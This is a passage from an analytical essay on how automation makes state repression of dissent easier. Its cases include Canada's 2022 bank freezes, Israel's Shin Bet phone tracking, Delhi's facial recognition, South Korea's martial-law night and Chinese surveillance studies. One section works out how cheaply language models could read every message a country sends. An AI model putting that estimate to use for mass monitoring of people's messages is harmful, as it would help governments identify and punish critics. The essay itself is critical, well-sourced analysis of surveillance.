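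One of its orders used the financial crime enforcement system against the protesters. Banks already checked customers against lists of terrorists and people under sanctions. Now they also had to look for anyone taking part in the banned protests, freeze that person's assets and report them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or the intelligence service. Crowdfunding sites had to register with the agency that tracks money laundering. The order changed the rule and the target list in the enforcement chain, but banks still applied the penalty through their existing procedures. They could freeze assets without a court order, and the order gave customers no way to appeal.

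Between 15 and 23 February, the RCMP gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and entities, and the banks froze about 257 accounts, according to Canadian Lawyer. Some were joint accounts, so the freezes also cut off relatives who had not protested. The RCMP said it had never given the banks a list of donors, despite rumours that banks were freezing the accounts of people who had given the convoy small sums.

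By 23 February, police had cleared Ottawa. The government revoked the emergency that day, and the banks released the accounts. The freezes had lasted only days, and neither a court nor an election had ended them.

The government argued that the blockades were doing serious economic damage and that existing laws had failed to clear them. A public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test for an emergency. He also thought the order should have included a way for people to get their accounts unfrozen.

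In January 2024, however, Justice Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency. He also held that the government had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure by not requiring "some objective standard" before banks froze an account, meadowlakeNOW reported. The government said it was unfair to judge its decision with hindsight.

The Canadian government lost again on 16 January 2026, when the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) confirmed that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) explains that the judges treated the sharing of banking information as a search without a warrant. They also held that the limits on assembly and travel were so broad that they applied to peaceful protesters.

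These rulings establish the facts more firmly than anything in the American cases, but the law is still unsettled. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that the court agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal. The first judgment came almost two years after the freezes, and the final one will come more than four years after. Both are too late to help the people who could not pay their rent in February 2022, though a future government would have to think harder before doing the same thing.

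It is also less clear than in Georgia that the authorities were punishing dissent. They would have responded to trucks parked across the capital for three weeks whatever the drivers believed, and some of the protesters broke ordinary laws. But the order applied to everyone at a banned assembly. In Mosley's view, the accompanying regulations would have covered a person who merely stood on Parliament Hill with a placard.

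### Israel's phone-tracking tool

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, has a database that its staff call "the Tool". It holds records of calls and phone locations for practically everyone in the country, though not what people say. A 2002 law lets the agency collect this information to prevent terrorism and protect the state.

In March 2020 Israel's government used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet track down people who had been near someone with Covid. About six weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that this could continue only if parliament passed a law, which it did in July. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with health investigators or who reported no contacts.

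On 10 May 2021, police and Palestinians clashed at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Many Palestinians in the area then received a text message in Arabic, signed by Israeli intelligence, accusing them of taking part in violence at the mosque and warning that they would be held accountable. Lawyers estimated that hundreds of people received it. According to the Associated Press investigation by Burke and colleagues, Majd Ramlawi, then 19, was serving coffee in the Old City when he received the message, and he said he had nothing to do with the unrest.

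The Shin Bet used its tracking technology to send these messages. The state later acknowledged that some had reached people who were not involved, but it defended the method. Rights lawyers allege that the agency was intimidating Palestinians who had merely prayed, lived or worked nearby. Phone location is a poor guide to what someone was doing. In 2020 the state comptroller found that only about 3.5 per cent of the people quarantined because of the Tool were infected, against 24 per cent of those found by human investigators. Being near a riot is even weaker evidence of taking part, because a crowded holy site has many more worshippers and shopkeepers than rioters.

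The Supreme Court's Covid rulings did not protect Ramlawi, because they restricted the Shin Bet's use of the Tool for contact tracing but not its original use for security. The agency could text him under its security role, which covers a riot much more clearly than an epidemic. It had already had the Tool for nearly two decades when the epidemic began, so describing the messages as Covid surveillance turned on protesters gets the order slightly wrong. Contact tracing did, however, make many more Israelis aware of the Tool.

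A new government took office in June 2021. When the Omicron variant arrived that November, the government brought back the Covid tracking by emergency regulation, then dropped it after a few days.

### Facial recognition in Delhi

Delhi's police acquired facial recognition software in 2018 to find missing children, after the city's High Court pressed them to do more. Police told the court that year that the software's success rate was about 2 per cent.

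In December 2019 large protests broke out against a new law that gave non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries an easier path to citizenship. The *Indian Express* reported that police had filmed the protests and extracted faces from the footage. They then used the software to check people arriving at a rally by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, to keep out those they saw as troublemakers. Police said religion played no part in how they built their sets of images. They had started using the software to find missing children less than two years earlier, and no new law had authorised its use on protesters.

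Riots in north-east Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslim, in February 2020. The home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament the next month that software had identified more than 1,900 people from footage of the violence, using photographs from voter cards and driving licences. Identifying people who committed murder and arson is a legitimate use of such a system, but voters had not given their photographs for that purpose. Critics also accuse the police of pursuing Muslims and organisers of the earlier protests more readily than others who took part. Shah's figures show that the police searched official photographs on a large scale, but not how many of those identified were guilty or whether the police applied the same effort to both sides.

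The risk of error is hard to judge from outside. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, learned through a freedom of information request in 2022 that police counted a similarity score of 80 per cent or more as a match. In a database of millions, many strangers look fairly alike, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean that the match has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Police could also keep investigating people who scored below 80 per cent. Police said that officers checked each match by other means before acting on it.

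Police were still using facial recognition in investigations more than two years after the newspaper report. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, but the law lets the national government, which controls Delhi's police, exempt state bodies on grounds such as public order.

### Elections and unwritten policies

Elections did little to help the people in these cases, partly because protesters are often unpopular. Polls in February 2022 found that most Canadians supported the emergency powers, and the party that used them won the next election, in 2025. In India, Modi has stayed in office throughout.

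The United States lost a safeguard after a change of government. In 2023, under President Biden, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a directive setting department-wide rules for facial recognition. By October 2025, under President Trump, DHS had removed the directive from its website, and the state of Illinois alleges in a lawsuit that the department had rescinded it by February 2025, according to Biometric Update. A later administration could restore the directive, but DHS can keep existing face scans for 15 years.

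Courts could review a policy more easily when the government had published it. Canada published its order on bank accounts and Israel published its Covid regulations, so judges could read them and decide whether they were lawful. The Maine observers first had to prove that a policy existed, and the government held the records they needed. The department gave the court a memo on respecting First Amendment rights, but as of March 2026 it had not published a replacement for its rules on facial recognition.

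## Why does automation make repression easier?

The immigration agents in Minneapolis and Maine had to follow observers' cars, photograph them and look up the owners. A government that punishes its critics has always needed many people for such work, and some of them refuse, stall or talk to reporters. Automation can reduce the number of people a government needs and the cost of watching everyone else. It can also help the government find an offence to hold against a chosen critic and, at the extreme, could make a bad law impossible for anyone to break.

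### Rulers need people to obey

Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, yet revolutions sometimes succeed. In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished power, a group's ability to act together, from violence, which depends on tools (Arendt, 1969). She argued that a government's advantage in violence lasts only while soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons can change hands within hours, as they did in the Hungarian revolution. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. During the 1968 student protests in France, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to win the support of his generals because commands alone were not enough.

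Arendt saw robot soldiers as the one possible exception, because they could remove the human factor and permit "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

Human soldiers are an unreliable protection too. Arendt thought Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in a massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. Iran's security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026 without robots. The protection depends on how often armed people hold back, and how much difference it makes when they do.

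In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to topple a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of full success rather than failure were about 46 times as high when security forces defected. Defections made no statistically significant difference among violent campaigns.

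The figure of 46 comes from only 94 campaigns, and the data do not show whether soldiers defected before or after a campaign began to win. Soldiers may abandon a ruler because they can see he is about to fall, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause. In their data, defections occurred in only about 52 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. The others may have won because civil servants changed sides instead.

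Other researchers now dispute the larger claim that made this work famous, that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which has the same title as the article. They reported that the book had misstated some results and that others changed under small, reasonable adjustments to the statistical model. Chenoweth's website has carried an erratum and corrected tables since April 2026. A ruler may depend on obedient soldiers whichever kind of campaign works better, but the dispute is a reason not to rely heavily on the statistics.

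Security forces often refuse orders in quieter ways than mutiny. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, whereas desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. Even shirking may be enough to thwart a ruler who is short of time.

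### The soldiers who stalled in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. Helicopters carrying special forces needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. According to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused permission three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes while lawmakers hurried to the chamber. At about 1 a.m. they voted 190 to 0 to revoke martial law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

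Other officers stalled too, and no soldier fired at a citizen that night. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes a commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade who kept the live ammunition himself and ordered his troops to avoid contact with civilians. All seven members of the military counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers sent to the commission passed the time eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store.

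Some participants had reason to make their own part sound better. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out but had not passed it on, according to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun of the 1st Airborne Brigade later testified that Kwak had phoned him shortly before the vote and relayed the order, adding that he could cut off the electricity if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*.

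Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the generals tried to carry out most of Yoon's orders and that field commanders below them made the difference. By Won's account, the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, did not help to arrest the people on Yoon's list. But Newsday (2025) reported that the Constitutional Court removed him from office in December 2025 for sending officers to block lawmakers from reaching the vote.

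The soldiers' reluctance was only part of what defeated Yoon. Staff barricaded doors, and thousands of civilians blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. The soldiers' stalling gave these efforts time to work. Kim's refusal seems to have been closer to ordinary procedure than to protest, since he asked why the helicopters were coming and did not get a clear answer.

Nine months later the defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, according to Xinhua's report on another of his trials, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). He appealed against the life sentence, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*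 (Kim, 2026).

### Police that cannot feel ashamed

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025), the American legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that an automated system would not hesitate or feel shame, as a human soldier can. He gives an example from Seoul, where an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. The soldier pulled it back and pointed it at her, but he backed down when she asked whether he wasn't ashamed of himself.

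He adds that a commander with automated police needs fewer officers to dominate a city or a country, and that in the extreme case one person could do it without any human supporters. He also says that automated enforcement has no employees who might leak documents or, like Lee, testify against a superior.

Tokson describes where the technology could lead. The police robots he found in American cities in 2025 mostly carried cameras and sensors, though robot dogs in New York could open doors. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects robots in China to progress from supporting human officers to arresting dissidents themselves. But he describes the present Chinese system as corrupt, costly and dependent on a lot of human effort. Tokson also assumes that machines obey every order from their commander, which is less certain for language models because developers train them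 to refuse some requests.

A ruler who relies on machines still needs people to build, program and repair them. Roger Berkowitz accepts this about military drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), but he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers or secret agents who arrest and kill dissenters. A technician who updates a face-matching database never has to look at the people it flags. In Zhengzhou, the officials who investigated the red codes blamed only five people for them.

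Those five still relied on police to deal with the depositors who arrived. The technicians an automated system still needs may also have more leverage than a soldier, because one engineer who refuses to work might stop every camera in the city. But a ruler can choose a few engineers carefully, pay them well and replace any who object. The need for operators makes Tokson's lone dictator unlikely for now, but it is much weaker evidence against his broader claim that automation lets a smaller and more loyal group control everyone else.

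Automation also removes less of a check on routine enforcement than on a confrontation with a crowd, because staff seldom refused to carry out routine enforcement. American tax officials could have thrown out the weak cases against activists in the early 1970s but rarely did. People are less likely to refuse to process a form than to refuse to drag an elected politician out of parliament. So far, governments have mostly automated the routine work.

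### The price of reading everyone's messages

Most people used to escape close attention from the authorities partly because watching them was expensive. Machines can lower that cost. Hartzog and colleagues cite the K5, a security robot on the market in the mid-2010s, which could scan 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated cost of $6.25 an hour, a dollar less than the US federal minimum wage. Some enforcement even pays for itself through fines. Philadelphia's red-light cameras brought in $17 million in 2013.

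Language models could bring a similar change to the reading of messages. If a country's 10 million people each send 50 messages a day, they send 500 million in total. Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. At an average of 30 tokens per message, that is 15 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read every message for $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year.

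People would find the same job almost impossible. The messages contain about 11 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so the country would need about 94,000 readers, slightly more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff.

Prices vary between models, but the conclusion would hold even at $10 per million tokens, a hundred times the assumed price. The bill would then be $150,000 a day, or about $5.50 per resident per year. The model also needs instructions, and an operator who sends 300 tokens of them with every message would process eleven times as much text. Sending messages in large batches avoids most of this increase. The model's answers cost extra, but each can be a single word.

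However, a government has to get hold of messages before it can read them. Public posts are easy to collect, but private messages are harder because many services encrypt them so that even the company carrying them cannot read them. To get these, a government would have to make companies weaken the encryption, put software on people's phones or seize the phones.

Then someone has to check what the model finds. If it flags one message in a thousand, there will be 500,000 flags a day to review. Hartzog and colleagues cite a police officer in Modesto, California, who spent a few hours each morning reviewing about 40 possible red-light offences and rejected about a fifth of them. At that pace he might manage 100 in a full working day, so 500,000 flags would require about 5,000 reviewers. A government that cares little about false positives can skip the review or have a second model do it.

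Acting on the flags can take even more work if it means seizing cars, as in Iran, though freezing bank accounts takes little. A government also does not have to act on every flag. It may only want to find the two hundred people organising a strike. The number of officers then matters much less, and automated reading solves what used to be the hardest part, which was finding those people.

### An offence for everyone

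A government that records everybody will find that almost everybody breaks the rules. Hartzog and colleagues ran an experiment on a commuter's drive of about an hour, along a route with at most two police cars on any given day. They found that a system sampling the car's speed continuously could have issued a typical driver more than 500 tickets on a single trip.

If software detects 500 offences by a driver before work, nobody is going to fine the driver for all of them. An official or a setting in the software has to determine which offences to ignore, so enforcement becomes selective. Tokson argues that pervasive surveillance could give American police legal grounds to arrest nearly anyone for something like speeding or jaywalking. Under current law, an arrest also lets police search the person, the car and, to a more limited extent, the home.

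Officers who wanted to catch a critic breaking a minor rule once had to follow the critic around and wait. With a searchable archive, they can start with the critic's name and search past records for a violation.

Suppose cameras in a city record each resident breaking some minor rule 50 times a year, and police issue a fine for one offence in a hundred. The average resident gets a fine every two years. If the police decide to fine a union organiser for every offence, she gets 50 fines in a year. Every fine is valid, and a judge who looks only at her file will see nothing wrong. The 73 fines against Gota Chanturia in Georgia added up in a similar way, although the rule behind them mainly affected protesters to begin with.

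Automation gives authorities a large supply of small offences that they can use against people who have done nothing serious. They can also enforce laws selectively without cameras, as Ren Zhiqiang's embezzlement charge shows.

Automation could also make the abuse easier to prove. The cameras that recorded the organiser's 50 offences also recorded her neighbours' offences, which went unpunished. Victims of selective enforcement usually lack evidence of such cases to compare with their own. The footage helps her only if a court or a journalist can obtain it before the police delete it. An agency that wanted to avoid the comparison could save footage only of people on its target list.

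### Room to break the rules

An authority could avoid favouritism by punishing every offence it detects. Online copyright enforcement comes fairly close to this. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* describes bots that constantly scan the internet and send takedown notices with almost no human involvement. Recipients must remove the material or show that it does not infringe.

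Hartzog and colleagues think applying the law this completely would be a mistake, because legislators probably assumed enforcement would take effort and officials would use judgement. A driver who speeds to get a patient to hospital may have a legal defence, but the camera records only the speed. They therefore propose that when an agency automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep or add human effort at another. Iowa City drafted a strict version of this for traffic offences. Its ordinance barred the city from using automatic cameras, number plate readers or drones unless an officer was present, saw the offence and issued the ticket in person.

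Designers can sometimes prevent an offence instead of punishing it. Hartzog and colleagues quote the Harvard legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who wrote in 2008 that "few would choose to tolerate a murder", so people would probably accept a design that made murder impossible. A more realistic example is a car that will not start for a drunk driver. Zittrain was warier of preventing lesser offences this way, because authorities tolerate much harmless rule-breaking that perfect prevention would end.

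Prevention is a particular problem for dissent. People who break a law on principle, as Martin Luther King did, can use their arrest and trial to make their case in public. A system that stops them beforehand takes away that opportunity. The red codes in Zhengzhou did this by keeping depositors from reaching the demonstration.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney took the argument further in 2026, in Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*. They point to same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were once illegal and which most people considered immoral. Attitudes softened before the laws changed. They argue that some people had to break the law without being caught so that others could see how little harm resulted, and that the change could not have happened if surveillance had caught all of them.

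This is a plausible reading of history, but strict enforcement can also provoke reform. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures against red-light cameras, and 59 per cent of voters then supported a ban. But drivers are a majority of voters almost everywhere in the United States. Gay Americans in the 1950s could not have won such a vote, and for a small, unpopular group the chance of going unnoticed may be the only protection.

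Imperfect enforcement does not give everyone the same freedom, however. Hartzog and colleagues concede this, citing the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh on traffic stops in the United States. Police often stop a car for a trivial offence to look for evidence of something else, and racial stereotypes affect whom they stop. A speed camera applies the same limit to every driver, and Joh argues that widespread automated traffic enforcement would eliminate many of these stops.

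That argument is strong for speeding but weaker where the system has to recognise people. Tokson notes that facial recognition in the United States has been less accurate for women and for Black, East Asian and American Indian people. Police also decide which neighbourhoods get the cameras. And treating everyone alike does not help if the rule itself is aimed at a particular group, for example if a system fined every participant in a banned Pride march.

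Governments can also automate detection while leaving officials free to choose whom to punish. This may suit a repressive government better than perfect enforcement, which would also punish the ruler's friends. It also complicates the remedy that Hartzog and colleagues propose, which is human review. An officer who reviews each case can show mercy to a driver on the way to hospital, but can also choose to punish only the government's critics. Human review protects dissenters only when someone independent of the government can see which cases the reviewers dropped, and why.

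## Does automated surveillance reduce dissent?

Automation makes it cheaper to watch people, but it does not necessarily reduce protest. The effect is hard to measure because governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble. A city with a lot of facial recognition may have more protests than its neighbours even if the technology reduces them, much as a district with many police patrols may have more crime. Most of the good evidence comes from China, where researchers have found ways around this problem.

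### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best-known study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), uses weather data alongside two sets of Chinese records. The first is a list of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. These episodes include protests, but also public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something. The second is a database of almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. The four economists picked out the contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial recognition. One of these, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system that covered at least 30 million people.

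They first found that unrest leads police to buy the technology. When a prefecture (a city and the counties around it) had more unrest than usual in one quarter, its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it more than preparing for it.

Because security agencies buy facial recognition after unrest, the economists could not measure its effect by comparing places that had bought a lot with places that had bought little. They needed a cause of unrest that had nothing to do with the police, so they used the weather. From 18 daily measurements, such as rainfall and wind speed, a statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The economists then tested if weather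 that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect where security agencies already owned more facial recognition.

Weather that favors unrest was associated with a smaller increase in unrest where the police had more facial recognition technology. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies) in favorable weather went with a rise of about 0.92 standard deviations in unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Adding high-resolution cameras to the facial recognition roughly halved the effect of the weather, while cameras alone made no difference.

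In average weather, the estimated difference in protests between places with more and less facial recognition was close to zero. The difference appeared when conditions favoured unrest, so the result does not mean that the technology prevents a quarter of protests. It seems to limit surges more than it lowers the everyday level. A government may care most about surges, since protests that spread are more dangerous to it.

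Beraja and colleagues tested whether the result could arise because well-run or wealthy cities have both less unrest and more technology of every kind. They repeated the analysis with facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, and found no significant effect on unrest. They also could not explain their original result by earlier unrest or by the career ambitions of local leaders.

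The main weakness of the design is that police purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random. A police force that buys facial recognition after a riot may also recruit informers or put pressure on local editors. The economists controlled for police hiring and got almost the same estimate, but informers would not appear in hiring records. Their simplest estimate also narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but meets it once they control for differences in population.

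GDELT also relies on news reports, and officials who are good at surveillance may be good at keeping protests out of the news too. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest. They also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently.

A year after buying the technology, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. This fits the argument that automation lets a ruler depend on fewer people, though the finding covers only new recruits, not the size of the whole force. The economists warn against crediting China's political stability mainly to AI, and claim only that it supplies part of the state's capacity for coercion.

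*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, covers far more protests and reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on how many protests a city had. Protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, and some seem to have moved to areas 200 to 400 metres away.

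These are associations, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. But both studies found that cameras do little on their own. If that is right, identification is the link in the enforcement chain that matters, because people can put up with a camera that films a crowd more easily than with one that leads police to their door.

### More political prisoners

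MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes Beraja as saying the technology "is effective in chilling unrest". A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful acts because they fear being watched or punished. But the unrest data would look the same if the police had detained the organisers and nobody had become more fearful.

There is evidence that police did detain more people. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase connected population databases to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and included a list of people whom police wanted to watch closely. Long before Henan had health codes, the system alerted local police if someone on this list booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, and the police could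 send officers to stop the trip.

The second phase added networks of street cameras, which came into use in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012, and covered 660 of China's roughly 3,000 counties and urban districts. Xu compared changes in the number of known political prisoners in these places with changes elsewhere between 2006 and 2017. Before the last and largest wave, the numbers in the two groups had changed in almost the same way. After the cameras arrived, the counties with cameras each detained an average of about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. The average for all counties was 0.13, so Xu describes the number as almost doubling.

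The increase is small in absolute terms, at about 60 extra known prisoners a year across 660 counties. The data draw on lists from human rights groups, which cannot have found everyone. Even 60 people could matter a great deal if they would have organised others.

Xu argues that surveillance helps a dictator by identifying committed opponents. A government that cannot tell them from people with mild complaints has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by spending on welfare. Once it can tell them apart, it is cheaper to lock up the committed opponents. The spending figures fit this theory. Counties in the areas that finished the first phase early spent about 4 to 12 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere, and the shortfall in benefits was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security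 spending. If Xu is right, people who never think of protesting also lose out, because the government has less reason to buy their support.

However, Xu measured repression, not dissent. By 2017 the number of political prisoners in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, which a government would see as a success, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, which would worry it. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

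### Expecting others to stay at home

A later study, *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023), tested whether surveillance discourages dissent among people who have not been arrested. The experiment took place in 2019 with 539 students at two Chinese universities. They read about an invented dispute in which their university had moved students from a new dormitory to a worse one and refused to refund the price difference. In the scenario, students were discussing a complaint to the Ministry of Education. Some participants then read that the university was monitoring students digitally, others that it was using student informers, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part.

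The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about the surveillance. Those who read about digital monitoring became less willing to complain and expected fewer others to join in. Their estimates of turnout fell by 16 percentage points more than the comparison group's, from a typical level of about 44 per cent. Reading about informers reduced expected turnout by a similar amount. Xu's analysis suggests that these expectations discouraged students more than any loss of trust in fellow students did. Joining a complaint is riskier when few others do, so surveillance can discourage someone who isn't especially afraid of it but thinks others are.

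Digital monitoring and informers differed more in how much resentment they caused. Informers reduced students' trust in one another by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, and digital monitoring by 0.6. Only informers clearly lowered approval of the university. Xu thinks people mind software less because no person is visibly prying into their lives. This may help explain why digital surveillance has spread so widely with so little resistance.

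The experiment probably exaggerates how much a new surveillance system would change behaviour. The comparison group was assured that the university did not know who was taking part, which no real protester in China could rely on. Students also only said what they would do about a housing complaint, which is very different from joining a march against the government.

Xu also used evidence from outside the experiment, a national survey that was under way when explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship increased sharply afterwards. People interviewed after the explosions were less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government than those interviewed just before, but trust in other people had not changed. The drop in confidence was larger in provinces with more surveillance capacity, which makes it less likely that the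 disaster alone caused it.

People also hold back in much less risky situations. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, ran an experiment with about 5,000 people in Kazakhstan. Participants who saw a reminder of government surveillance before a set of political questions were less likely to answer the sensitive ones. The effect was small, but the reminder was only a few words on a screen. The experiment measured reactions within minutes, so it doesn't show how people behave after living with surveillance for years.

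### Ten threats among a million people

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian make the most developed sceptical case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). They accept that AI helps authoritarian rulers but doubt that it can pick out future opponents from a whole population. Software that tries to do this gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which police act. As with face matching, lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better technology cannot remove it.

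The dilemma is severe because serious opponents have a very low base rate, meaning they make up a tiny share of the population. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. If that means it correctly flags 99 per cent of the threats and correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else, it will catch nearly all ten. But it will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 false positives. Only about one in every thousand people it flags will be a threat.

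The general formula makes it easier to see what drives this result. Let b be the base rate, s the share of real threats that the software catches, and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Then the share of flagged people who are real threats is:

s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is 0.00001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, which gives about 0.001. Because b is so small, reducing f, the share of innocent people wrongly flagged, changes the result far more than catching the last few threats would.

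Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no amount of processing power can change this formula, but a government can change the numbers that go into it. The first row of this table is their example, and the other two use invented numbers to show what a higher threshold might do.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Real threats caught, out of 10 | False positives | People flagged for each real threat |
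|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1,000 | About 126 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 21 |

In the last row, the dilemma remains because the police miss half the threats, but their list has only 105 people, which a small team could investigate by hand. The police might manage even the longest list once. If each of the 10,000 names took an officer a day, about 45 officers could investigate them all in a year. They could not keep up if the software produced a new list every week.

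It is unclear whether any system can predict dissent well enough to flag only one innocent person in 10,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian give two good reasons for doubt. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. They use code words, leave their phones at home or, like demonstrators in China in November 2022, hold up blank sheets of paper. Officials also distort the data, under-reporting trouble when their superiors want to hear that an area is stable and exaggerating it when their superiors want vigilance. A language model that can follow the meaning of a conversation may cope with new slang better than a list of banned words does, but it cannot analyse an unrecorded conversation in a park.

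Whether someone is a threat can also change. Many of the people who protested against lockdowns in 2022 had probably not planned to oppose the government a month earlier. Software designed to find committed opponents would have had little basis for flagging them.

### A thousand people at a march

The threshold argument is much weaker when police already have pictures of the people they want to punish. Suppose they film 1,000 people at a banned march and search for each face in a database of official photographs. The software returns the right name for 900 people, the wrong name for ten and no name for 90, so about 99 per cent of the 910 names are correct. Police may fine ten people who stayed at home, whereas the earlier example produced 10,000 false positives.

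The difference comes from the base rate. Everyone whose face the police searched for was at the march, so the police were not looking for a rare trait in a large population. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept this point, and say the difference between identifying someone whose picture is already on file and predicting who is risky is "not of degree but of kind".

Facial recognition can still lead police to punish the wrong people at the march. If 50 of the 1,000 were reporters or people leaving work, the software would still name most of them correctly. More accurate software would not help them, because the mistake is the decision to treat everyone on film as a protester. Georgian police made a similar decision when they fined people for standing on a road that was already closed.

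The base rate matters again when police use cameras to look for a few people in a large crowd, as in Moscow's metro. If a million passengers pass the cameras in a day and 100 of them are on the target list, the software might recognise 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag one in every 10,000 of the others, or about 100 people. More than half the alerts would then be false. An officer can correct most of these errors by looking at a passport, but police have no equally quick way to correct a wrong prediction that someone is planning a protest.

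Police can also make prediction easier by using identification to narrow the group they search. Suppose that five of the 900 marchers they correctly identified are organisers, and that police run the same 99 per cent accurate software on only these 900 people's messages. It will flag about five organisers and nine others, so more than a third of the people it flags will be organisers, compared with one in a thousand when it scanned the whole population.

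Officials used pictures of people at a protest to issue fines in Georgia and a list of bank customers to assign red codes in Henan. Neither required predicting who might become an opponent. Anastasopoulos and Lian have therefore found a serious limit on authoritarian governments' ambition to make such predictions, but much of what those governments already do does not depend on them.

### When fear is the aim

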